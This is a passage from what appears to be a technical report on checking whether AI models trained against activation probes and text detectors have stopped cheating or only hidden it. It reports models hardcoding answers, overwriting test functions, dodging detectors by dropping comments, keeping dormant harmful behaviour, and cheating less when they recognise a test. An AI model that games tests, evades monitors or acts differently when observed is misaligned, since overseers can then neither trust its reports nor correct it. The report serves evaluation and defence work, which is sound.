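| No permission to cheat, editable tests | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| Fitted only on editable tests, applied to read-only ones | 0.959 | 0.671 |
| Trained-in cheating by another model on other tasks | 0.634 | 0.917 |

Each version failed on a test where the other did fairly well. MultiMax had done better in validation on the original training data, which did not predict its failure on the new tasks. In the last row, the writing model, the tasks and the origin of the cheating all differ, so the result shows that transfer can fail but not which change was responsible. The honest and cheating programs also came mostly from different models, and the probes may partly have detected that difference.

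How well MultiMax detects a cheat it wasn't fitted on also depends on the kind of cheat. When Jiang and colleagues left hardcoding out of the fitting data, MultiMax still detected it with an AUROC of 0.992, but when they left out tampering with tests, its AUROC on tampering was only 0.764.

### A detector kept out of training

Jiang and colleagues also trained coding models against a text detector based on word counts. The detector's AUROC for separating cheating from honest programs fell from 0.96 at the start to 0.14 by step 240. Late in training, 46% of the programs that passed the visible tests were cheats. By then the cheats had few comments, and the detector gave low scores to 339 of the 344.

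The activation probe, which was not used in this training, flagged 96% of the same cheats. Most of those cheats came from a few runs, so this is strong evidence about a few models, not a general detection rate. A simple check that looked mainly for the visible tests' inputs and outputs in the program caught 89%, but it also flagged 17% of the honest programs that passed. Removing comments had hidden the cheating from one detector without changing the code that the others used.

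In other runs, the researchers penalized the probe's own score. Late in one set of these runs, MultiMax still separated cheating from honest programs with an AUROC of 0.94, but this estimate is based on only 36 cheats and has an interval of 0.79 to 1.00. It doesn't show whether a probe would still work if the penalty were applied for longer or to a stronger model.

### Validating the detector on the trained model

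Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that is useful early in training may later fail to detect cheating. The evaluator therefore needs some known examples of the trained model cheating, even if the tasks of most interest have no behavioral label.

For the coding model, cheats to test the detector on can come from separate problems that do have held-out tests, or from problems whose visible tests include a wrong expected output. If neither produces any cheats, a prompt that permits cheating may, but a detector that catches prompted cheats could still miss unprompted ones. A comparison model trained without a monitor can provide cheats learned in training. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B learned without any prompting to overwrite the function that tested its programs, and did so 79% of the time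 after about 80 to 100 training steps. However, cheats from a comparison model don't show whether the detector works on the model trained against a monitor.

It makes sense to try more than one detector on the known cheats. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared six methods on seven tasks that involve analyzing a chain of thought, and none was best on all of them. A small sample is enough to rule out a detector that misses most cheats. If a detector catches 18 of 20 known cheats from the trained model, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate is 70 to 97%. If it catches only 2 of 20, then finding no cheats on the remaining tasks is almost no evidence that the model didn't cheat on them.

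## Fitting new probes after training

Training can shift a model's activations relative to an old probe's boundary, so the probe may stop flagging anything even though the activations still separate cheating from honest programs. An evaluator can check for this by fitting a new probe to the trained model's activations, which often works where the old one has failed. The evaluator needs controls to interpret either result, because a new probe's success does not show that the behavior continues, and its failure does not show that the behavior is hidden.

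### Why a low score in training is not enough

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that a classifier used in training can drop to chance accuracy while the information it was trained to detect remains. They trained small networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They also tried to remove information about the writer's race (estimated partly from dialect), gender or age. To do this, they kept training a classifier, the adversary, to predict that attribute from the network's internal state, while training the network to make the adversary fail.

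In the sentiment and race experiment, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then stopped training the network and fitted a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in training. The other experiments gave similar results, with the adversary at about 50% each time.

| Task and attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversary in training | Fresh classifier, after training with an adversary |
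|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The training had removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's score suggested. Larger adversaries and groups of up to five helped in some cases, but none removed all of it. The adversary was never frozen, so even a monitor that keeps learning during training can end up with a misleadingly low score.

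### Fitting and comparing the probes

For the coding model, the procedure is as follows.

1. Collect programs from the trained model and label each one as cheating or honest without using the monitor.
2. Run each prompt and program through the model and record its activations at several layers. Use either fixed positions or the average over the program's tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes.
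3. Divide the programs into one set for fitting probes, one for choosing the layer and settings, and one for the final test. Keep all programs for the same problem in one set, so that a probe cannot score well by recognizing the problem.
4. Fit a linear probe and a small nonlinear one.
5. Compare their AUROCs on the test set with the old probe's.
6. Repeat the procedure on the starting model, using its own programs and the same number of each kind.

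The linear probe is usually a logistic regression, which turns the score w·h + b into a probability:

P(cheating) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A probe's accuracy on the examples used to fit it is almost meaningless. With 4,096 numbers per activation and only 500 examples, a linear probe can nearly always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Penalizing large weights reduces this problem, but testing on new examples is the only way to tell whether the probe has found a real pattern.

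The choice of position can also change the result. *Represented but misread* (2026) fitted probes to each model before and after post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), and tested each probe on the version it was fitted to. At the positions of the text itself, probes for the text's authorship worked about as well after post-training as before. At the last position, where the model was about to answer, they worked less well after post-training in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. An evaluator who checked only the last position might have concluded that the models had lost some of the information.

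The evaluator should record both the old probe's alarm rate and its AUROC. Suppose honest programs used to score around −2 and cheats around +2, with an alarm threshold of 0. If training lowers every score by 3, cheats will score around −1 and the alarms will stop. The AUROC will not change, because cheats still score higher than honest programs.

| Old probe's alarms | Old probe's AUROC | Fresh probe's AUROC | Likely explanation |
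|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | High | High | The scores moved below the threshold together |
| Stopped | Low | High | A different direction now separates cheats from honest programs |
| Stopped | Low | Low | Probes of this kind cannot separate them at this layer and position, or there were too few examples |

### Running the original model over the new text

An old probe's score can fall because the trained model writes differently or because its activations have changed for the same text. To separate these causes, the evaluator can run the trained model's exact text through a copy of the original model and apply the old probe there. Since neither the copy nor the probe has changed, a lower score must come from the text. Cundy and Gleave used this method when comparing the lie-detector scores of three trained models.

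| Old probe on the trained model's activations | Old probe on the original model's activations, same text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The trained model's internals |
| Low | Low | At least the text |

If both scores are low, the model may have stopped cheating, or it may be cheating in a form that the probe does not detect. The evaluator needs a behavioral label to tell which. The evaluator can also run the trained model on old programs in which the original model cheated. If the old probe now gives those programs low scores, the model's internals have changed, because the text is the same as before.

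*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) used this kind of cross-reading in training to get reasoning models to stop writing once they could give the right answer. A frozen copy of the original model processed each response, a frozen probe scored the copy's activations, and responses with high scores earned no reward. The model being trained could not lower its score by changing its own activations, so it had to change what it wrote. On 131 competitive programming problems, the probe flagged 7.6% of its responses, compared with 26.7% of responses from a model trained without the filter.

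That fall could still have come from wording that slipped past the probe, so Parekh and Goyal made new labels by cutting off the reasoning at each step and forcing an answer. The frozen probe separated the two kinds of response with an AUROC of 1.000 before, during and after training. A language-model judge that did not see the probe's scores rated 73% of the filtered model's responses as free of such padding, against 49% for the comparison model. Another judge compared pairs of responses to these problems and found the comparison model's more padded in only 57% of pairs. The perfect AUROC calls for some caution. The same probe had scored 0.928 on held-out data when it was first fitted, so the later examples were probably easier to tell apart.

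Training sometimes barely changes what a probe reads from a model's activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model to correct its own false claims, using probes on the original model's activations as the reward. They then used the same probes to choose the best of 32 corrections. In the one run they tested, the success rate was nearly the same whether the probes read the original model's activations or the trained model's. But the training did not reward the model for changing its own activations, so a model penalized based on its own activations could behave differently.

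Cross-reading cannot detect a cheat that leaves no trace in the text. If one model copies a number from a hint and another works it out, but both write the same words, the original model's activations on those words will be the same in both cases.

### Training against frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compared frozen probes with probes that changed during training, then fitted new probes afterward. The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose tendency to refuse the researchers had removed. The honesty experiments used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

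At each step, the model wrote answers to eight prompts of each kind, such as harmful and benign requests. A probe gave every token a score z, with positive scores meaning harmful or dishonest. With a single probe, training minimized

average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL

The probe term reaches zero once every token scores −1 or less. The KL penalty kept the model close to its original behavior on ordinary instructions. No term in this formula specifies a good answer to a harmful request.

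Besides frozen probes, the researchers tried updated probes, which continued training from their current weights after each step, and retrained probes, which started from scratch each time. The detector was either a single probe or a set of probes that flagged a token if at least one probe flagged it. They fitted the harmfulness probes to 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from an existing dataset.

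Training against frozen probes drove the penalty to zero but left harmfulness above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, an automated score from 0 to 1 for how far an answer helps with a harmful request. The activations for harmful and benign answers had shifted together, so they were still separable. The updated and retrained probes turned with the changing activations, by up to about 90 degrees, and harmfulness fell sharply in both cases.

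Honesty also improved with updated probes. The original model scored 0.47 on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The score rose to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with a set of nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear ones. These gains are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers chose the best training step for each model using the same 100 prompts they used to score it. For harmfulness, they chose the step on one set of prompts and tested on another.

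Harmfulness fell partly because some answers were useless for any purpose. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish of chicken fajitas. When asked for a plan to post fake reviews, it counted upward from 1. Disrupted text like this made up a large share of the answers to harmful prompts, particularly from Mistral, while explicit refusals made up at most 1%. In the honesty test, the answers stayed coherent, and where they improved, the trained model challenged a false premise or admitted something that the original model had concealed.

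The researchers also tried to undo the training by removing refusal directions, the directions in a model's activations on which refusals depend. This raised the harmfulness of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. In the four models trained with updated probes, it changed harmfulness by between −0.03 and +0.07. These models already rarely refused, so the attack had little to remove. Harmfulness rose by 0.18 to 0.22 in three of the four models trained with retrained probes.

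Ordinary fine-tuning restored much more of the harmful behavior. After training on 400 harmless conversations, the Llama model trained with updated nonlinear probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama stayed near 0.12. The other three probe-trained Llama models in this test also became harmful again. The harmful behavior in these models was therefore dormant, although some had shown almost none of it in direct tests.

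### The same AUROC with and without the behavior

The table combines harmfulness on 40 direct requests with the AUROC of fresh linear probes. "Nonlinear" means a set of 16 nonlinear probes.

| Model | Probe used in training | Harmfulness | Fresh-probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | Linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | Linear, updated | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | Nonlinear, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 |
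| Mistral | Nonlinear, updated | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Llama | None | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Llama | Linear, frozen | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Llama | Linear, updated | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Llama | Nonlinear, frozen | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Llama | Nonlinear, updated | 0.05 | 0.87 |

For each model and type of probe, updating the probe instead of freezing it lowered harmfulness by between 0.31 and 0.66 but changed the fresh-probe AUROC by at most 0.01. Each AUROC comes from 250 examples of each kind and has a standard error of about 0.015, so differences this small are within sampling error. Fresh probes recovered harmfulness equally well whether the behavior continued or had nearly stopped. An evaluator who saw only the last column could not tell which models still helped with harmful requests.

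A high AUROC is therefore evidence only that the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text. The researchers present this as good news because it means that training against updated probes need not destroy the information that later monitors use, and their results support that claim. But the fresh-probe AUROC is almost no help in telling a hidden behavior from a lost one.

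One example suggests part of the reason. The researchers ran a new probe over an answer in which the trained Llama had turned a request about bombs into a dessert recipe. The average score was low, but the highest scores fell on the word "bomb". The probe was responding at least partly to the topic, which is the same whether or not the model helps.

### Supplied text or the model's own outputs

That study fitted its new probes using existing answers that the trained model had read but not written. A coding model that never cheats may likewise represent the difference between a hardcoded program and a general solution when it reads both.

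The examples used to fit a probe can also differ from the behavior that matters. The honesty probes were fitted on conversations in which the model was told to lie, and new probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on held-out examples of the same kind. On examples from MASK, their AUROC was 0.73 for the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 after the model was trained. The improvement in honesty and the near-perfect AUROC therefore concern different kinds of dishonesty.

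A probe fitted to the model's own outputs shows whether its activations differ when it cheats. This is closer to what the evaluator wants to know, but it requires enough examples of cheating. If the coding model cheats in 1% of its programs, finding 100 examples means labeling about 10,000 programs. Those labels already show that the behavior continues, so the probe is useful mainly for detecting cheating on unlabeled tasks.

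An evaluator who finds no cheats in the model's own output can fit a probe only to supplied text, and that probe can show only what the model represents. Readers therefore first need to know who wrote the text when they interpret a reported fresh-probe AUROC.

### When the AUROC falls

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fitted probes to a model's own outputs. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model with no safety training, to respond to toxic internet comments. A separate text classifier labeled each response as toxic or not. They trained each probe on 500 responses, using each response's average activation at one layer.

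They trained the model in two ways. For DPO, the model wrote five responses to each comment. Either the text classifier or the probes scored the responses for toxicity, and training favored the least toxic over the most toxic. For supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate toxic comments, sometimes with a penalty for activations that a frozen probe scored as toxic. The "held-out" probes in the table were fitted before training but not used in it.

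| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 0.11 | n/a | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, 1 probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, 10 probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
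| Fine-tuning, 10 probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22 to 23% of responses were toxic. DPO with the text classifier reduced toxicity the most, to 11%, and also gave by far the lowest fresh-probe AUROC, 0.770. No probe was used in that training, so the model was not rewarded for evading one. An evaluator who treated a falling AUROC as proof of hiding would have concluded that the model with the least measured toxicity was hiding it. Toxicity rose by more than half in the fine-tuned models, and fresh probes still worked well on them.

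Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probes encourages the model to keep the features that the probes detect, because the model has to distinguish preferred from rejected responses. The lower AUROC may also have simpler causes. The toxic responses that remained after training may have been milder and therefore harder to separate from the rest. The model may also have learned to write toxic responses that the classifier guiding its training missed. Because that classifier also supplied the labels, true toxicity would then be higher than 11% and the labels used to test the probes would be less accurate.

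Small samples could be another cause. If the fresh probes were again fitted on 500 responses, only about 55 of those would have been toxic. The held-out probes had a higher AUROC, 0.866, although they were never fitted to the trained model's activations. Since they were also linear, the activations must have contained more linearly readable information than the fresh probes detected. When a fresh probe does worse than an old one, the evaluator usually needs more examples.

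The results come from one small model and one random seed, and Wehner and Fritz describe them as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the 95% Wilson interval around 11% runs from about 6% to 19%. That range includes the 14% and 15% from the other DPO runs, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain. Wehner and Fritz also say they cannot tell whether DPO with probes removed toxic reasoning or left it in place and only made the responses harmless.

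### Nonlinear probes

A linear probe can miss information that depends on a combination of features. Suppose a problem's visible test expects either yes or no, and a program always returns the same one of those answers. Let x₁ be +1 if the test expects yes and −1 if it expects no, and let x₂ encode the program's answer in the same way. The program matches the test when x₁ × x₂ = 1. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ separates matches from mismatches, so a linear probe fitted to these two numbers does no better than chance when all four combinations are equally common.

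A nonlinear probe can combine the two numbers and classify every program correctly. But the model may have recorded the numbers without comparing them, in which case the probe does the comparison itself. Activations usually retain a lot of information about the input, so a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn almost any property visible in the text. Its success may show only that the property can be worked out from the input.

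In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang devised a way to measure this problem. They fitted probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorizing which tag went with which word. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

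| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorizing. Cutting it to 10 hidden units (the intermediate values it computes) barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. In a harder task about sentence structure, nonlinear probes found information that the simpler ones missed. An evaluator can therefore start with a linear probe, try a small nonlinear one, and give little weight to a result that appears only with a large one.

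Nonlinear probes are most useful when the developer trained against linear ones, because the information may then survive in a form that linear probes cannot detect. In the harmfulness experiments described above, fresh linear probes could still detect it. Even after the developer trained against sets of nonlinear probes, fresh linear probes reached 0.85 on Mistral and 0.87 on Llama.

### Controls

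The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and fit the probe again. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) randomizes either the labels or the activations in the fitting data and then tests the probe on the original test set. If the coding evaluator has kept the fitting and test problems separate, the AUROC with shuffled labels should average about 0.5. A clearly higher average suggests that the sets share information, for example through near-identical problems.

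One shuffle is not enough, because the result varies by chance. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) used random labels and random directions as controls and scaled its results by the spread of each. The same idea works for AUROC:

distance from chance = (real AUROC − average shuffled AUROC) / standard deviation of shuffled AUROCs

If the shuffled results average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.04, a real AUROC of 0.70 is five standard deviations above that average. If their standard deviation is 0.12, as it might be with only a few cheats, the same AUROC is only 1.7 standard deviations above the average and could easily be due to chance.

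Random labels are good for catching memorization and leaks, but they do not show whether a probe has read a property from the model or computed it from the text. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for Hewitt and Liang's control task just memorizes words, so the task may not resemble the real one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompted the language model reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

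A text-only baseline tests whether a probe detects anything beyond what is visible in the program. The evaluator fits a classifier to the programs themselves, using word counts or simple features of the code, and compares its AUROC with the probe's. If both reach 0.95, the probe's score does not show that the trained model's internals contain any additional information. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, features of the finished files detected cheating about as well as one of the activation probes. A stricter baseline is a new probe fitted to the original model's activations on the same text. The trained model's probe must outperform this one to suggest that training has added something to the model's internals.

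The most direct control is a model that never had the behavior. The evaluator gives it the same supplied text and fits a probe in the same way. If the probe for cheating reaches an AUROC of 0.90 on a coding model trained with the loophole closed, an AUROC of 0.90 on the suspect model is no evidence of hidden cheating. Hewitt and Liang ran a similar comparison using an untrained network on top of ELMo's basic word representations. A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from the untrained network and 96.6% from ELMo's second layer, so nearly all of that accuracy was available without the trained layers.

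### Comparing a decoded fact with the answer

Probes can reveal more about behavior if they predict a fact that the model should report. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The training rewarded the model for claiming that the conclusion followed, even without a valid proof. In some runs, the model came to make this claim for most puzzles in which it was false. A linear probe fitted before this training could still predict from the model's activations whether the conclusion followed.

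Here too, the information remained readable while the behavior changed greatly, this time for the worse. But this probe predicts whether the conclusion follows, so the evaluator can compare its prediction with the model's answer to each puzzle. If the probe is accurate and the model keeps giving the opposite answer, the model does not simply lack the information. For the coding model, the evaluator could fit a probe to predict whether a program will fail unseen tests, then look for programs that the model calls correct but the probe predicts will fail. Such a mismatch would still not show that the information influenced what the model wrote. The evaluator can test that only by changing the activations.

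## Changing internal states to see what drives behavior

Even an accurate fresh probe may be detecting information that the model does not use to cheat. For instance, it might detect that the model is about to write the kind of comment that often accompanies a hardcoded answer. Erasing that information would change the comments but not the cheating. To find out what information the model uses to cheat, an evaluator has to change the model's activations while it runs (an intervention) and measure whether it cheats more or less often.

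### Three kinds of intervention

The first kind removes a direction, usually one that a fresh probe has found. If w is a direction of length 1, then w·h is how far the activations h extend along it, and subtracting that part gives

h′ = h − (w·h)w

Suppose h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8). Then w·h = 2, and h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). This makes w·h′ = 0, so a probe that reads only this direction gives every program the same score. Later layers may restore the information, so evaluators often remove the direction at several layers.

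Zero is not always a neutral value. If honest programs average −5 along w and cheating programs average −1, setting every program to 0 moves the honest ones past the typical cheat. Moving each program to the honest average μ avoids this:

h′ = h + (μ − w·h)w

The second kind, steering, adds a direction:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is often the average activation on examples of the behavior minus the average on matched examples without it. α sets how strongly to push the model toward the behavior, and a negative α pushes it away. If α is too large, the model writes nonsense.

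The third kind swaps activations between two runs. The evaluator gives the model two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the expected output in the visible test, and copies the activations at one layer and position from run B into run A:

h(A) ← h(B)

If the program in run A then returns the expected output from prompt B, the copied activations carried the value that the model was hardcoding. Swapping doesn't require a probe, and it uses activations that the model really produces. But it replaces everything at that position, so it doesn't show which part of the activations mattered.

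### Measuring the effect

The effect of an intervention is the change in the behavior's rate, measured on the same prompts with the same behavioral label:

effect = r with the intervention − r without it

Almost any large enough disturbance to a model's internal states will change what it writes, so the evaluator also needs to measure the effect of equally large changes in random directions. These invented numbers illustrate a clear result.

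| Change to the activations | Cheating programs | Honest, correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% |
| Remove the cheating direction | 25% | 48% |
| Equal change in random directions, average of 20 | 58% | 19% |

Removing the direction lowers cheating by 35 points and random changes lower it by 2, so 33 points of the drop come from removing that direction in particular. The share of honest, correct programs also rises. If it had fallen to 5%, the intervention might have reduced cheating only by damaging the model's ability to write code.

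A control that removes a random direction should change the activation by as much as removing the probe's direction does. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically carries only about 1/64 of an activation's length. If the length is 100, removing a random direction changes the activation by about 1.6, while removing the probe's direction might change it by 10. A fairer control subtracts the same amount along a random direction u, giving h′ = h − (w·h)u, where h is the activation, w is the probe's direction, and u and w both have length 1. The control also needs several random directions, since even with 20, a probe direction no better than random would have about a 1 in 21 chance of beating them all.

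Evaluators also need to compare the obfuscated model with one that never had the behavior, especially when steering. Steering hard enough along a "hardcode the answer" direction could make almost any coding model hardcode answers, as could a few examples in a prompt. The evaluator can therefore raise the steering strength α in small steps in both models and compare the values at which each starts to cheat.

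| Intervention | Result | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a freshly found direction | Cheating falls much more than with random directions | The model was using that direction |
| Remove a freshly found direction | No change | The model doesn't need it at that layer, has a backup, or relies on a different direction |
| Add a direction | Cheating returns at a much lower strength than in the comparison model | The machinery for cheating probably survived |
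| Add a direction | Cheating appears at about the same strength in both models | Steering can create the behavior, so the test can't separate the models |

An evaluator learns little from removing a direction in a model that no longer cheats, because there is no cheating left to reduce. Removal is more useful when the behavioral label shows that the model still cheats and the evaluator wants to know whether a fresh probe is reading part of the cause of the cheating or only a by-product.

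A behavior may still be present even if an intervention fails to bring it out. For example, removing refusal directions had little effect on the Llama models trained against updated harmfulness probes, but their harmful behavior was only dormant.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed in *Amnesic Probing* that a model can contain information without using it. They studied whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, relies on grammatical information to make those predictions.

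They first fitted a linear classifier to predict a property, such as each word's part of speech, from BERT's final activations. They removed the directions the classifier used, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this until a new classifier did at most about one point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the stripped activations to the layer that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

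BERT's original accuracy was about 94%, because in this experiment it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy from guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
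| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it a lot, far more than the random control did. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removing a property hurt word prediction.

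A direction can also carry other information that happens to go along with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model as extra input and retrained the prediction step. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the loss of that one property could account for the damage. (Some of the recovery came from the retraining itself, which added 3 to 4 points even when they had removed nothing.)

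The method fails on the sixth property, each word's grammatical relation to another word. Erasing it meant removing 738 directions from BERT's activations, which have only 768 dimensions. This cut word accuracy to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also cut it to 12.3%. When the word being predicted was masked, both figures were 4.7%, so the experiment gave no evidence either way. An evaluator who has to remove hundreds of directions before a probe for cheating stops working will have the same problem.

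"Unused" also applies only to the layer and task tested. The researchers changed only the final activations, and they suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. With the word hidden, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of the result with the word visible.

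### Toxic components that training bypassed

Interventions can also show what training did to the mechanism behind a behavior. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO made GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, less toxic.

Part of each layer in such a model works like a set of switches. Each switch i has a pattern k it responds to and a fixed vector v that it adds to the activations x when it is on:

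output = sum of mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(x·kᵢ)

The function σ turns the match between x and the pattern into a strength m. Each vector v makes certain words more likely, and some of these vectors promote insults and obscenities. The researchers found them by fitting a toxicity probe, which was 94% accurate on internet comments, and picking the 128 vectors closest to it in direction.

To confirm that the directions mattered, the researchers subtracted each one separately from the final layer's activations while the model continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. An automated tool scored the results from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

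| Version of the model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Probe direction subtracted | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| One toxic vector subtracted | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Main direction shared by the toxic vectors subtracted | 0.268 | 23.5 |
| After DPO, nothing subtracted | 0.208 | 23.3 |

The strength of each subtraction was chosen so that perplexity roughly matched the DPO model's. At that perplexity, subtracting a single direction achieved most of the reduction that training did.

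DPO had barely changed the toxic vectors or any of the model's other weights. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. But on the same prompts, the toxic switches were much less active. Tiny changes spread over many layers had shifted the activations away from the patterns that turned those switches on. When the researchers made the switches easier to activate, the model produced toxic text again.

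By this report's definitions, the toxicity was dormant. The result fits Jain and colleagues' view that fine-tuning puts a thin wrapper around an ability that survives. It also shows that comparing weights before and after training is a poor way to tell whether a behavior has been lost, since changes too small to notice in any one place more than halved the toxicity score.

This result may not generalize. Toxicity in a model this small is largely a matter of which words come next, while cheating on a program involves a longer series of choices. The researchers also generated the toxic examples for DPO by pushing GPT-2's activations with the same probe they used to find the toxic vectors, which may have made those vectors look more central than they would after training on ordinary text. And turning a switch up can produce toxic text even if its earlier drop in activity doesn't explain all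 of the improvement. Holding the switches at their original strength in the DPO model would show how much of the improvement depends on that drop.

### Whether the model recognizes a test

A monitored coding model might cheat less in tests because it recognizes them. Its measured cheating rate would then be lower than its rate in ordinary use, no matter how many outputs the evaluator labeled.

Models carry information about whether they are being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could separate test prompts from prompts in real use. Newer models often also write about being tested. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported on the institute's tests of unreleased models. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated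 in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A figure like 96% measures how often the recognition occurs, but it could occur in every episode without affecting the model's choices. To measure its effect, evaluators vary the recognition and count the misbehavior again.

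#### Telling the model that it is in a test

The easiest way to change a model's internal states is to change the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task designed to tempt models into a shortcut and added one line at the top: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Took the shortcut, original prompt | Took the shortcut, with the added line |
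|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line cut the newer model's cheating by 27 points and the older one's by only 4. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, its cheating rate when it doesn't suspect one could be higher than 34%. The line might also work as a hint to behave well, regardless of what it reveals about testing. A control line that mentions good conduct but not a benchmark would separate these two effects.

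This work took a few days and covered a single task, and its author calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with a flawed grader, so its near-zero cheating rate on most of the purpose-built traps poorly predicted its behavior elsewhere.

A prompt can change what a model writes in its reasoning as well as how it behaves. 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI told its agents a monitor was watching, they wrote noticeably less reasoning. An evaluator who varies such a prompt should count cheating from the agents' actions rather than from their reasoning.

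#### Suppressing the recognition inside the model

Steering may be able to convince a suspicious model that it isn't being tested, which is hard to do with a prompt. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The researchers steered against internal features related to evaluations and against directions built from pairs of sentences calling a scenario fictional or real. The model mentioned being tested less often, and in some cases it gave more misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the change at 0% to 8% and concludes that the model had been faking good behavior. The figures don't establish this, because steering can also create misbehavior.

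Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests) describes a later experiment with controls for this. The researchers built three directions from matched pairs of prompts:

- an agent that recognizes it is in a test, against one that doesn't;
- outputs that someone is monitoring, against outputs that nobody is;
- an agent that behaves differently when observed, against one that behaves differently when unobserved.

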